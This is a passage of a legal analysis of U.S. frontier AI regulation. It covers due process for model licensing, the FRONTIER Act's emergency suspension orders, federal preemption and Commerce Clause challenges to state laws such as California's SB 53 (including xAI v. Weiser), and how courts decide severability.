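Even if its model is not speech, a developer can demand a fair procedure, because the government may not take property without due process of law. But the developer must have a legal claim to what it would lose. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not have to explain why it had let a lecturer's one-year contract end, because he had no legal claim to another year. Mark and Scher therefore recommend licences that lapse unless the agency renews them. This would help the agency less than they suggest, because a developer would still have a claim to renewal if the statute said that anyone meeting certain conditions *shall* receive it. They also want approval to start as early as "model ideation", which would weaken the developer's due process claim but strengthen its speech claim, since the agency would be reviewing research plans.

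A company that already holds a licence usually has a right to be heard before losing it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended Paul Bell's driving licence after a child cycled into the side of his car. Bell was uninsured and had not deposited money to cover the family's claim, and the state refused to consider his argument that he was not at fault. The Supreme Court held that, before suspending his licence, Georgia had to decide whether there was a reasonable possibility that he would have to pay. Likewise, an agency that wants to suspend an AI company's licence because it considers a model dangerous must first hear evidence on whether the model is dangerous.

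Courts decide how much of a hearing someone is owed, and when, under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which let the government stop disability payments before holding a full hearing. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. A frontier model may earn billions of dollars a year, and officials may easily misread a technical test, so the developer will usually have a good case for a hearing before the agency acts.

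In an emergency, the government may act before holding a hearing, but the hearing must follow quickly. Chicago could seize rotten poultry in the early 1900s without first hearing from the warehouse. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court allowed the immediate suspension but found a due process violation because state law did not ensure a prompt hearing afterwards, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension first. In 1988 the Court accepted a longer delay under a federal law that could leave a suspended bank official waiting 90 days for a decision. A grand jury had already indicted the official, which made a mistake less likely.

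### Juries and fines

Fines raise a separate issue under the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in federal civil cases of the kind that common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury in a federal court because fraud is an old common-law claim and a fine is meant to punish.

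The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had let an agency impose fines for breaches of workplace safety rules. It explained that those rules were new technical standards that did not come from the common law. A fine for releasing a model without a licence resembles the fines in *Atlas Roofing*, while a fine for lying in the application resembles the fraud penalties in *Jarkesy*. Congress can avoid the dispute by requiring the government to sue for every fine in an ordinary federal court. The Seventh Amendment does not require a jury for an order that only suspends a model. It also does not bind the states, so a state licensing agency would have to check its state's constitution.

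### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would not require advance approval for a model, but it would give the Commerce Secretary a power with much the same effect. Under section 8, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk.

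The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings.

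| Requirement | What section 8 provides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An express power, and a bar on using any other federal power for the same purpose | Satisfied |
| Delegation | A defined danger, with figures for deaths and damage | Satisfied |
| Clear standard | The same definition, but no stated probability | Probably satisfied |
| Prompt decision | 30 days after a request; the provisional order lapses after 45 | Probably satisfied |
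| Court review | Generally none until a final order; no deadline for judgment | Doubtful if the order restrains speech |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary at the agency hearing, but the developer must start the lawsuit | Doubtful if the order restrains speech |
| Fair hearing | Before suspension, or soon after it in an emergency | Probably satisfied |
| Jury | The Attorney General must sue for fines in a federal court | Satisfied |

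The bill's treatment of authority is its best feature. No official, including the President, could use an older statute to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The hearing is also reasonably generous to the developer, who would see all the information the Secretary relied on, though the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer. If a licensed verification organisation had reported the danger first, the government could compare that report to the indictment in the 1988 bank case, although a private assessor is a weaker check than a grand jury.

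Court review is the weak point, because a developer might wait about six weeks before it could bring an ordinary challenge to a provisional order. Disobeying the order during that time could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison. If the order lapsed without a final one, no court would ever rule on whether the facts had justified it. The bill allows immediate claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer would try to present its free-speech objection as such a claim, and a court would probably read the exception broadly to avoid leaving a constitutional right without a remedy.

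After a final order, the developer would have to sue in Washington, D.C., and show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful. *Freedman* placed both burdens, suing and proving the case, on the government. In a later case over fines, the judge could not reconsider whether the order was valid, so a jury would decide only whether the developer had broken it. The Supreme Court allowed a similar limit for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), because sellers had been able to challenge the controls in a special court.

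A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 handles this differently. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model, and no agency could suspend one by itself, according to Mehr News Agency's *Anthropic's Effort to Intervene in AI Lawmaking*, a Persian article drawing on Reuters and Politico. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak. It is weaker as regulation, but it comes closer to what *Freedman* requires. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, and that companies could contest a block in federal court.

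Going to a judge first need not take long, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough. Congress could also keep the Secretary's emergency order but make it expire after a few days unless a judge extends it. The government would then have to prove the danger early, and a model that really was dangerous would stay switched off.

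## State frontier AI laws against federal law and interstate commerce

A state reporting or audit duty that satisfies the First Amendment and due process can still fail on two grounds that would not apply if Congress imposed the same duty. First, the Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace an otherwise valid state duty by passing a statute. Second, the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has inferred that states may not burden that commerce in certain ways, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

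### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, takes three forms. In *express preemption*, Congress states in a statute which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, prohibits states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes and services. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the Act barred state attorneys general from enforcing their own guidelines on fare advertisements.

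*Field preemption* occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that match federal law. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Arizona could not punish immigrants for failing to carry federal registration papers, even though federal law already required them to carry them.

*Conflict preemption* applies when nobody could obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In 2011 the Court held that states could not make generic drug companies strengthen their warnings, because federal law required their labels to match the brand-name drug's. In 2000 it rejected a claim that state law required an airbag in a particular car, because a federal rule had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.

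California's SB 53 is fairly safe from express, field and conflict preemption for now, because Congress has enacted no statute on frontier AI safety. A developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents, as SB 53 requires, without breaking any federal law.

A president cannot displace state AI laws by executive order. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, while an executive order mainly directs federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules to comply with an international judgment. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), it said that a state law is not displaced merely because it interferes with federal officials' enforcement priorities. A federal agency's regulation can displace state law only if Congress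 has given the agency the necessary authority.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that the order does not preempt any state law or claim to. It directs several agencies to look for ways to remove state laws that the administration considers too burdensome. A leaked draft criticised SB 53 by name, but the final order named only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought this change made a federal attack on SB 53 "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain".

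The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. This part of the order most directly targets laws like SB 53, but its legal basis is poor. The commission regulates telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. The major questions doctrine would make it even harder to find that power in an old statute. The commission was supposed to begin after the Commerce Department published a list of "onerous" state laws, but the department had still not done so in late June 2026, according to WLF (2026), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation.

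The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its statute against deceptive business practices displaces state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent of any conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The theory is that a company forced to adjust a model's answers to avoid unequal outcomes would have to deceive its customers. Bullock replies that Colorado's law did not require false answers, and that a company could tell customers about the adjustments. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation. The theory hardly applies to SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about risk.

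The order's threat to withhold money may have more effect than its legal theories. The order told the Commerce Department to deny certain federal broadband grants to states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion is in the affected category nationwide. States could argue that Congress allocated the money for broadband and never authorised this condition. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island accepted similar arguments against the Department of Transportation's attempt to make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute sets a standard of review that strongly favours the government. Even a state that eventually won might lose years of funding first, a risk that California can bear more easily than a small rural state.

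### The Justice Department's task force

The order also created the AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department set it up on 9 January 2026, and its first known case was xAI's suit against Colorado. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had joined a suit against a state AI law.

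In August the department supported xAI again, in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

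An October memorandum merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force that also deals with criminal misuse of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new body took over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. It also coordinates the department's civil suits on AI, so states may still face federal challenges to their AI laws.

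### xAI v. Weiser

Colorado's SB 24-205 required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The state attorney general, Philip Weiser, could seek up to $20,000 per violation. xAI sued him on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* counts six constitutional claims, which Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) groups under four headings:

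- **Free speech.** Colorado would make xAI change how it trained and instructed Grok to suit the state's opinions, and make it publish statements about how it reduced bias.
- **Interstate commerce.** Colorado would regulate development that takes place entirely elsewhere. xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and no office in Colorado.
- **Vagueness.** The law left terms such as "historical discrimination" undefined and relied on the attorney general to explain them later.
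- **Equal protection.** The law exempted unequal treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, but covered other practices with unequal results.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the department's equal protection argument that a company required to prevent unequal outcomes between groups will have to treat people differently by race or sex. The department probably chose this argument because a federal statute lets the Attorney General join private suits about such discrimination. Its first case therefore did not depend on either theory the executive order had emphasised, interstate commerce or preemption by federal regulations.

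That same day, Weiser agreed with xAI to stop enforcement. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the agreement, let the federal government join, and suspended the deadlines in the case, according to Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. Both sides wanted the pause, and the judge did not decide whether any of xAI's claims was likely to succeed. WLF counts this as the task force's first win, but its statement that the court "fully blocked enforcement" is misleading.

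On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on notices to consumers. Colorado had already postponed the original law once, and a working group that Polis convened had published a proposed rewrite three weeks before xAI sued. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the FTC's July proposal still used the original law as its example, although Colorado had repealed it.

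Colorado repealed SB 24-205 under pressure before any judge held it invalid. Another state could therefore enact the same text without having to distinguish a ruling against it, and xAI cannot cite the case as authority against SB 53. A state that expects to lose in court also has a financial reason to repeal early, because under *Buckhannon* (2001) a plaintiff whose suit merely prompts a repeal usually cannot recover its legal fees under federal civil rights law.

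Sometimes political pressure stops a bill before anyone can challenge it in court. Utah's HB 286 would have required public safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10^26 computing threshold. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

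Much of the Colorado complaint would not work against SB 53, because SB 53 does not require a developer to change a model's answers or classify anyone by race. The commerce claim would carry over best, but not for xAI, which has its headquarters in California and so cannot argue that it has no connection with the state.

### Interstate commerce after *Ross*

Lawyers call the implied limit on state laws the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies when Congress has not used its power over commerce. A law that discriminates against companies from other states is almost always invalid. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike is invalid only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, mainly so that the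 boxes would advertise Arizona fruit, and the grower would have had to build a new plant to comply.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. The producers argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. They explained that the older cases the producers relied on had concerned discrimination, such as laws that stopped out-of-state sellers from charging lower prices in their home states.

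The justices divided on the *Pike* test. Five voted to dismiss the producers' claim. Three of them thought judges could not weigh a cost in dollars against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of pigs. Four of them, including two of those three, thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The other four justices would have let the claim continue.

Bullock concludes that state laws will generally survive if they do not purposefully discriminate against interstate commerce. That is a fair prediction for SB 53, but developers have more room to challenge such laws after *Ross* than his summary suggests, because six justices kept some form of the *Pike* test. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has used that test to argue that laws like New York's impose large costs for safety benefits that will probably never appear. Bullock answers that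 judges should leave this policy disagreement to legislatures, and that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws from the Arizona rule it was reviewing.

A developer has a better argument that SB 53 regulates conduct outside California. The pork law at issue in *Ross* applied only to meat sold in California, while SB 53's definition of a frontier developer depends on training and does not mention sales in the state. Read literally, it covers a Texas company that trains a model in Texas, uses it only there and has no Californian customers. That company would have to send summaries of the risks of its internal use to California. The Court did not approve a law with that reach in *Ross*, and it distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices had objected to an Illinois law that directly regulated share sales between people with no connection to Illinois.

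Even a company that sells in California can argue that the state is regulating the whole country. A developer usually trains one model for everyone, because training a separate one for each state would cost too much. If California required certain safety measures during training, people in Ohio would get a model built to California's rules. If another state required the opposite, no single model could comply with both. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down Illinois's requirement for curved mudguards on lorries, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and drivers would have had to change them on the journey.

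California would reply that the pork producers had much the same problem. Meat from one pig may go to several states, so a farmer who sells any of it in California may have to raise the whole animal by California's rules. The Court still expected companies to obey the laws of the states where they choose to sell. SB 53 also leaves each developer to write its own safety plan. The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough that one framework could satisfy most of their requirements, and they do not yet conflict as the mudguard laws did.

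The three laws do not discriminate on their face against out-of-state companies. Their thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, wherever the company is based. Illinois's audit requirement may fall mostly on companies from other states, but this alone does not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred oil refiners from running petrol stations in Maryland, even though the state had no refiners of its own.

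The state should therefore win against a company that offers its models in California. The Texas company with no Californian customers has a much stronger case, but a court could rule for it and leave the rest of SB 53 in force, perhaps by presuming that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct entirely outside the state. New York's law reduces the problem by covering only models developed, deployed or operating in New York. A legislature drafting a new law should include a similar limit.

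### What the federal bills would displace

Congress could settle most of these questions, and the current bills differ in how much state law they would displace. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would create federal duties and bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and reporting safety incidents to government bodies.

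Whether the FRONTIER Act would displace California's SB 53 may depend on the word "new". California would argue that it refers to duties enacted after the federal act, so SB 53 would stand. A developer would argue that it means any duty beyond the federal ones, and that the bill forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as to adopt them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, repeats the word without defining it. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over the word by listing the state laws it means to displace.

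The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would instead have imposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically target AI model development. WLF reports that it would still have allowed general laws and rules on how people use or sell AI products. The table is based on the assumption that the FRONTIER Act covers existing state laws.

| State provision | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Great American AI Act draft |
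|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Displaced | Probably displaced for three years |
| Writing and following a framework | Unclear, because the bill mentions only disclosure | Probably displaced for three years |
| Illinois's annual audit | Displaced | Probably displaced for three years |
| Incident reports to the state | Displaced | Unclear for incidents after release |
| Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | Unclear: a court might treat them as a form of registration | Unclear |
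| Whistleblower protection | Stands | Probably stands |
| California's training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Stands unless a disclosure concerns catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| General consumer protection law | Stands | Stands |

The FRONTIER Act could also leave some companies with no framework duty. Its bar on state rules protects every AI developer, but its own framework duty covers only those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI would escape both the state and the federal duty. The largest companies would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, but the section on state laws has no delayed starting date, so their state duties could end before the federal ones begin. If a court struck down a federal duty but left the preemption in place, nothing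 would replace the state law. Congress could reduce that risk with an inseverability clause.

Pairing preemption with federal duties for developers makes a bill easier to defend under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states not to pass laws, and that a preemption clause must regulate private parties. A bill that sets national rules for developers and protects them from additional state rules meets that requirement. A bare moratorium on state laws is easier to attack, although its supporters could argue that it regulates private parties by giving developers a federal right to be free of state regulation.

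According to WLF, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would displace state laws that conflict with its provisions, so a stricter state duty might survive if a company could obey both that duty and the federal law. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal centre develop voluntary best practices. WLF thinks this would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That seems doubtful, because the practices would not bind anyone and a court would look for much stronger evidence that Congress meant to exclude the states.

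The political prospects changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would displace only state laws that are less protective than the federal law. She has published a summary but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

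Such a federal floor would protect much of SB 315, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If the federal deadline for incident reports were five days, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force, but the federal deadline would replace California's ordinary 15-day one. Other comparisons would be harder. For example, Illinois requires large developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit report, while a federal law might require a broader audit but less disclosure. Congress would need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties.

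A federal floor could also help states against the interstate commerce argument. Congress may permit state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it must do so clearly. If the final text expressly allowed states to set stricter duties for frontier developers, a company that sells in Illinois would have little basis to argue that the state's audit requirement burdens interstate commerce too much.

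## When one provision falls: how a court decides what survives

A developer that defeats one duty in a frontier AI law will often ask the court to throw out the rest, while the government will want to keep it. Federal severability rules apply to an act of Congress, and state rules to a state law such as SB 53. Under both, courts traditionally consider whether the remaining provisions can work on their own and whether the legislature would still have wanted them. Judges and scholars disagree about whether a court can sensibly answer the second question.

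### The federal test

Courts usually start from the Supreme Court's decision in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it tried to protect workers who might lose their jobs as a result. Airlines that were hiring had to give preference to experienced employees whom other airlines had laid off. The Labor Secretary could write regulations for the programme, but either house of Congress could veto them. In 1983 the Court held in another case that such vetoes were unconstitutional, and 14 airlines then argued that the hiring duty was invalid too.

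A court first asks whether the rest of the law can operate without the invalid part. In 1922, the Supreme Court refused to save the rest of a federal law on futures trading because it would have had to rewrite the remaining provisions to make them work. The airline programme could operate without the congressional veto, since a veto has no effect until Congress uses it.

If the rest of the statute can operate without the invalid provision, the court asks whether Congress would have enacted it that way. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, considered how important the veto had been to the bargain in Congress and how much power Congress had given the Secretary in return. Legislators may refuse to give an agency a broad or controversial power unless they keep some control over it. But the Court ruled against the airlines because the statute itself said which workers had the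 right to a job and which airlines had to hire them, leaving the Secretary little to decide, and because members of Congress had paid the veto little attention in their debates.

This test is hard to meet for a party that wants the whole law struck down, because the court compares the remaining law with no law at all. Showing that Congress would have preferred the complete version is not enough. The appeals court had asked whether Congress would rather have had no protection for airline workers than protection without a veto, and the Supreme Court accepted that framing.

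### A severed exception and an inseverable ban

In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the challengers won their constitutional argument in the Supreme Court but did not get the relief they wanted. A 1991 law prohibits almost all automated calls to mobile phones. In 2015 Congress added an exception for calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political groups that wanted to make automated calls argued that the law now favoured debt collectors' speech over theirs. Six justices agreed that the exception violated the First Amendment, but seven thought the right remedy was to remove the exception, so the political groups still could not make their calls.

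Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that the ban had worked for more than 20 years without the exception. When a legislature adds an invalid amendment to a valid law, the Court has long enforced the original law without the amendment. Similarly, if Illinois later exempted some companies from its publication duty, and a competing frontier developer proved that the exemption discriminated unlawfully, the court would probably remove the exemption and leave the developer's duty in place.

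In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to sever the invalid part of a 1992 law on sports betting. The law prohibited states from authorising or licensing sports betting, and from running or promoting it themselves. It also prohibited private operators from offering betting under a state law that allowed it. The Court held that Congress could not forbid states to authorise betting, and struck down the other prohibitions as well.

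According to the official summary of the decision, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court reasoned that Congress would probably not have wanted to stop states from running sports lotteries if it had known that they could allow betting in private casinos. The law firm Wiggin explains that the Court also thought Congress had meant the rules for states and private operators to work together and would not have wanted the private rule to stand alone. The part of the decision on severability had six votes. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the main prohibition was invalid but did not join that part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*.

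The results in *Barr* and *Murphy* are fairly easy to reconcile, because Congress had added the debt exception to a law that already worked, whereas the ban on authorising betting was central to the 1992 law. The reasoning is harder to reconcile. Kavanaugh wrote in *Barr* that asking what Congress would have done "often leads to an analytical dead end", because judges cannot know how an earlier Congress would have reacted to a ruling it did not expect. He preferred a strong presumption that the rest of a law survives if it can operate. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, who had written *Murphy*, joined that part of his opinion. A party that opposes severance can therefore still cite *Murphy* as a majority decision, though its method has lost support.

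The difference could matter if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Suppose a court held that the act gave private verification organisations too much public power, and struck down their inspections. Illinois would want to revive its own audit, which the act had displaced. It could argue under *Murphy* that Congress would never have removed state audits without replacing them with federal inspections, and that the part of the preemption clause barring state audits must therefore fall too. The clause would probably survive under Kavanaugh's approach, because a bar on state audits can operate without federal inspections.

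### Where the power to strike down valid provisions comes from

*Severability as Conditionality* (Fish, 2015) argues that the Supreme Court has never explained why one invalid provision should let it strike down valid ones. Its main example is the 2012 challenge to the Affordable Care Act. Four dissenting justices would have struck down the entire act, including black lung disease benefits that nobody in the case had standing to challenge. Fish thinks the Court has several inconsistent tests and, in practice, seems to decide whether severance would be good policy.

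Fish argues that a valid provision should fall with an invalid one only if the legislature made the first conditional on the second. The legislature can do this expressly, with an inseverability clause. A court can also infer the condition if, without the invalid part, the remaining text would be nonsense, have no legal effect or serve no plausible purpose. Fish accepts that this rule will sometimes leave a law that no legislature would have chosen, but he would rather let the legislature repair it than have judges repeal valid provisions.

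Baude (2023) reaches a similar result in *Severability First Principles* from the nature of judicial review. The Constitution overrides a statute only where the two conflict, so a judge declines to apply the statute to that extent, and the rest remains law because Congress enacted it. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), for example, a statute authorized the Supreme Court to hear a kind of case that the Constitution did not let it hear. The Court refused to hear that kind of case but continued to apply the rest of the statute. On this view, an inseverability clause has legal force because legislators enacted it, while what they might have wanted has none.

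In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but wrote of his "growing discomfort with our modern severability precedents". He would prefer a court to decide only whether it can enforce the law against the party before it, leaving other parties to bring their own cases. Kavanaugh replied in *Barr* that the two approaches often produce the same outcome, because once the Supreme Court has ruled that officials cannot enforce a provision against one plaintiff, lower courts will follow the precedent and protect everyone else.

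Fallon agrees that judges should stop guessing how Congress would have voted. Congress might not have enacted harsh drug sentences if it had known what they would do to urban families, but they are still law. When a court strikes down one provision, he would let another fall with it if the other could no longer serve any purpose. He imagines a law that bars universities from employing professors who refuse to sign a loyalty oath, and requires all professors to register so that officials can check who has signed. If a court strikes down the oath requirement, the register is useless and should go too.

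Fallon disagrees with Thomas about how much else a court should do. He thinks that when a provision fails a test such as strict scrutiny, a court must sometimes narrow it to save its valid applications, which makes the court a kind of assistant to Congress. But he thinks a court may refuse and leave the choice to the legislature if it would have to choose among many possible new rules without clear guidance.

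### Cases in which the theories give different results

A judge who asks what Congress would have wanted may strike down the rule for private betting operators, as the Court did in *Murphy*. Fallon thinks that decision was wrong, because Congress had enacted the rule and nothing in the statute made it depend on the rule for states. On Baude's approach, too, the rule would stand unless something with the force of law provided otherwise. His approach therefore gives a long statute such as the FRONTIER Act the most protection, but it could also preserve a bar on state laws after a court struck down the federal duties.

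The theories also differ when a single provision is valid in some situations and invalid in others. *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England* (2006) concerned a New Hampshire law that required doctors to notify a parent before performing an abortion on a minor, with no exception for a medical emergency. As written, the law failed the constitutional test of the time, but the Supreme Court thought that judges might be able to block it only in emergencies and leave it in force otherwise. Fallon warns that a court following Thomas would stop after finding the law invalid, and that the precedent would then block it in every case. Baude would avoid this by treating each application of a law as separate unless some law provides otherwise.

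Suppose a court decided that SB 53 could not make a developer report its own model's deception, because the report requires a judgment about catastrophic risk. Fallon and Baude would probably both keep the duty to report a dangerous theft of model weights. The statute lists the two kinds of incident separately, so the court would not have to invent a dividing line.

The problem is harder when two provisions are invalid only in combination, as in *Seila Law*, the case about the consumer finance agency. Congress could have given the agency its powers or protected its director from dismissal, but not both. The Supreme Court removed the director's protection and kept the agency. Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that choosing which provision to remove was a policy decision. He would only have refused to enforce the agency's demand against the law firm that had challenged it. As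 a precedent, his approach would have let every other company refuse such demands. Fallon accepts Thomas's point that neither provision was invalid alone, but he would have a court choose the option that disturbs the statute least. Baude concedes that a judge has to look beyond the statute's text in such cases, because the Constitution rules out the combination but does not determine which provision should go.

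The Illinois audit requirement could create the same problem. Illinois can require access to records, and it can fine companies that break the law, so any Fourth Amendment defect would come from fining a developer for refusing access before it has had a hearing. A court could strike down the auditor's right of access, or it could instead forbid fines for refusal until a judge has ruled on the developer's objection. The second remedy would disturb the statute much less because the audits could continue.

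### California's three tests

None of these theories directly governs SB 53, because a federal court applies state severability law to a state statute. Fallon adds that a state cannot use its severability law to make federal judges redraft its statutes. Fish would leave the decision entirely to state judges because they may have broader powers than federal judges. The Ninth Circuit can already ask the California Supreme Court to settle an unclear point of state law.

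The leading California decision is *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011). To save money, the legislature passed a bill abolishing about 400 local redevelopment agencies. A companion bill let an agency survive if its community made payments for schools and other local services. The California Supreme Court held that the companion bill violated the state constitution but upheld the bill abolishing the agencies, so every agency had to close, including those that would have survived under the legislature's plan.

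An invalid provision is severable in California only if it passes three tests:

- **Grammatical:** the court can remove the invalid words and leave a text that still makes sense.
- **Functional:** the remaining provisions are complete enough to apply without the invalid one.
- **Volitional:** the legislature would have adopted the remaining provisions if it had known that the other one was invalid.

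California's volitional test resembles the part of *Alaska Airlines* that Kavanaugh criticised, so a California case can still depend on evidence of what legislators wanted. The Ninth Circuit explains that a court must decide whether they would have preferred the valid part to nothing. Their preference for the complete law does not settle that question. A severability clause creates a presumption that the rest of the law survives, but the absence of a clause does not prove that the rest must fall.

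California decisions support both keeping and striking down the rest of a law when one provision falls. In one school case, the state's highest court reasoned that supporters of a measure would be happy to achieve a substantial part of its purpose. But in *Metromedia v. San Diego* (1982), it refused to save part of a billboard ban because doing so would have left the city with a less effective law than it intended. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in 2013, when severing one part of a city's rules for public meetings would have meant the rules no longer prohibited the speech they targeted. A challenger to SB 53 will rely on the last two decisions and describe publication as the law's main purpose.

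New York courts also ask whether the legislature would have wanted the law without its invalid part. Illinois courts ask much the same question, and their answer has sometimes been no. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a limit on damages and other central parts of a law on personal injury claims, then held that the rest could not survive without them. An Illinois developer that defeated several of SB 315's main duties would cite that case to argue that the rest of the law should fall too.

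### The 90-day cure period in *NetChoice v. Bonta*

The litigation over California's children's act shows how hard the volitional test can be to apply. In September 2023 the trial judge blocked the entire act before it took effect, finding that the provisions NetChoice challenged probably violated the First Amendment and that the rest could not be severed from them. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order. It kept the block on the risk assessments and told the judge to reconsider what else could survive.

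The 2024 ruling also removed a provision that companies liked. Before suing, the Attorney General had to notify a company of an alleged violation, and a company that corrected it within 90 days avoided a fine. But this cure provision applied only to companies that had substantially complied with the rules on assessments. Its text made no sense without those rules, so it failed the grammatical test and the court struck it down along with them.

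NetChoice then argued that the rest of the act was invalid too, because the legislature would not have passed it without the cure period. In March 2025 the trial judge agreed and blocked the whole act a second time, partly for this reason. She noted that legislators had considered versions with no cure period and one with a 45-day period, but passed the bill only after it included a 90-day period.

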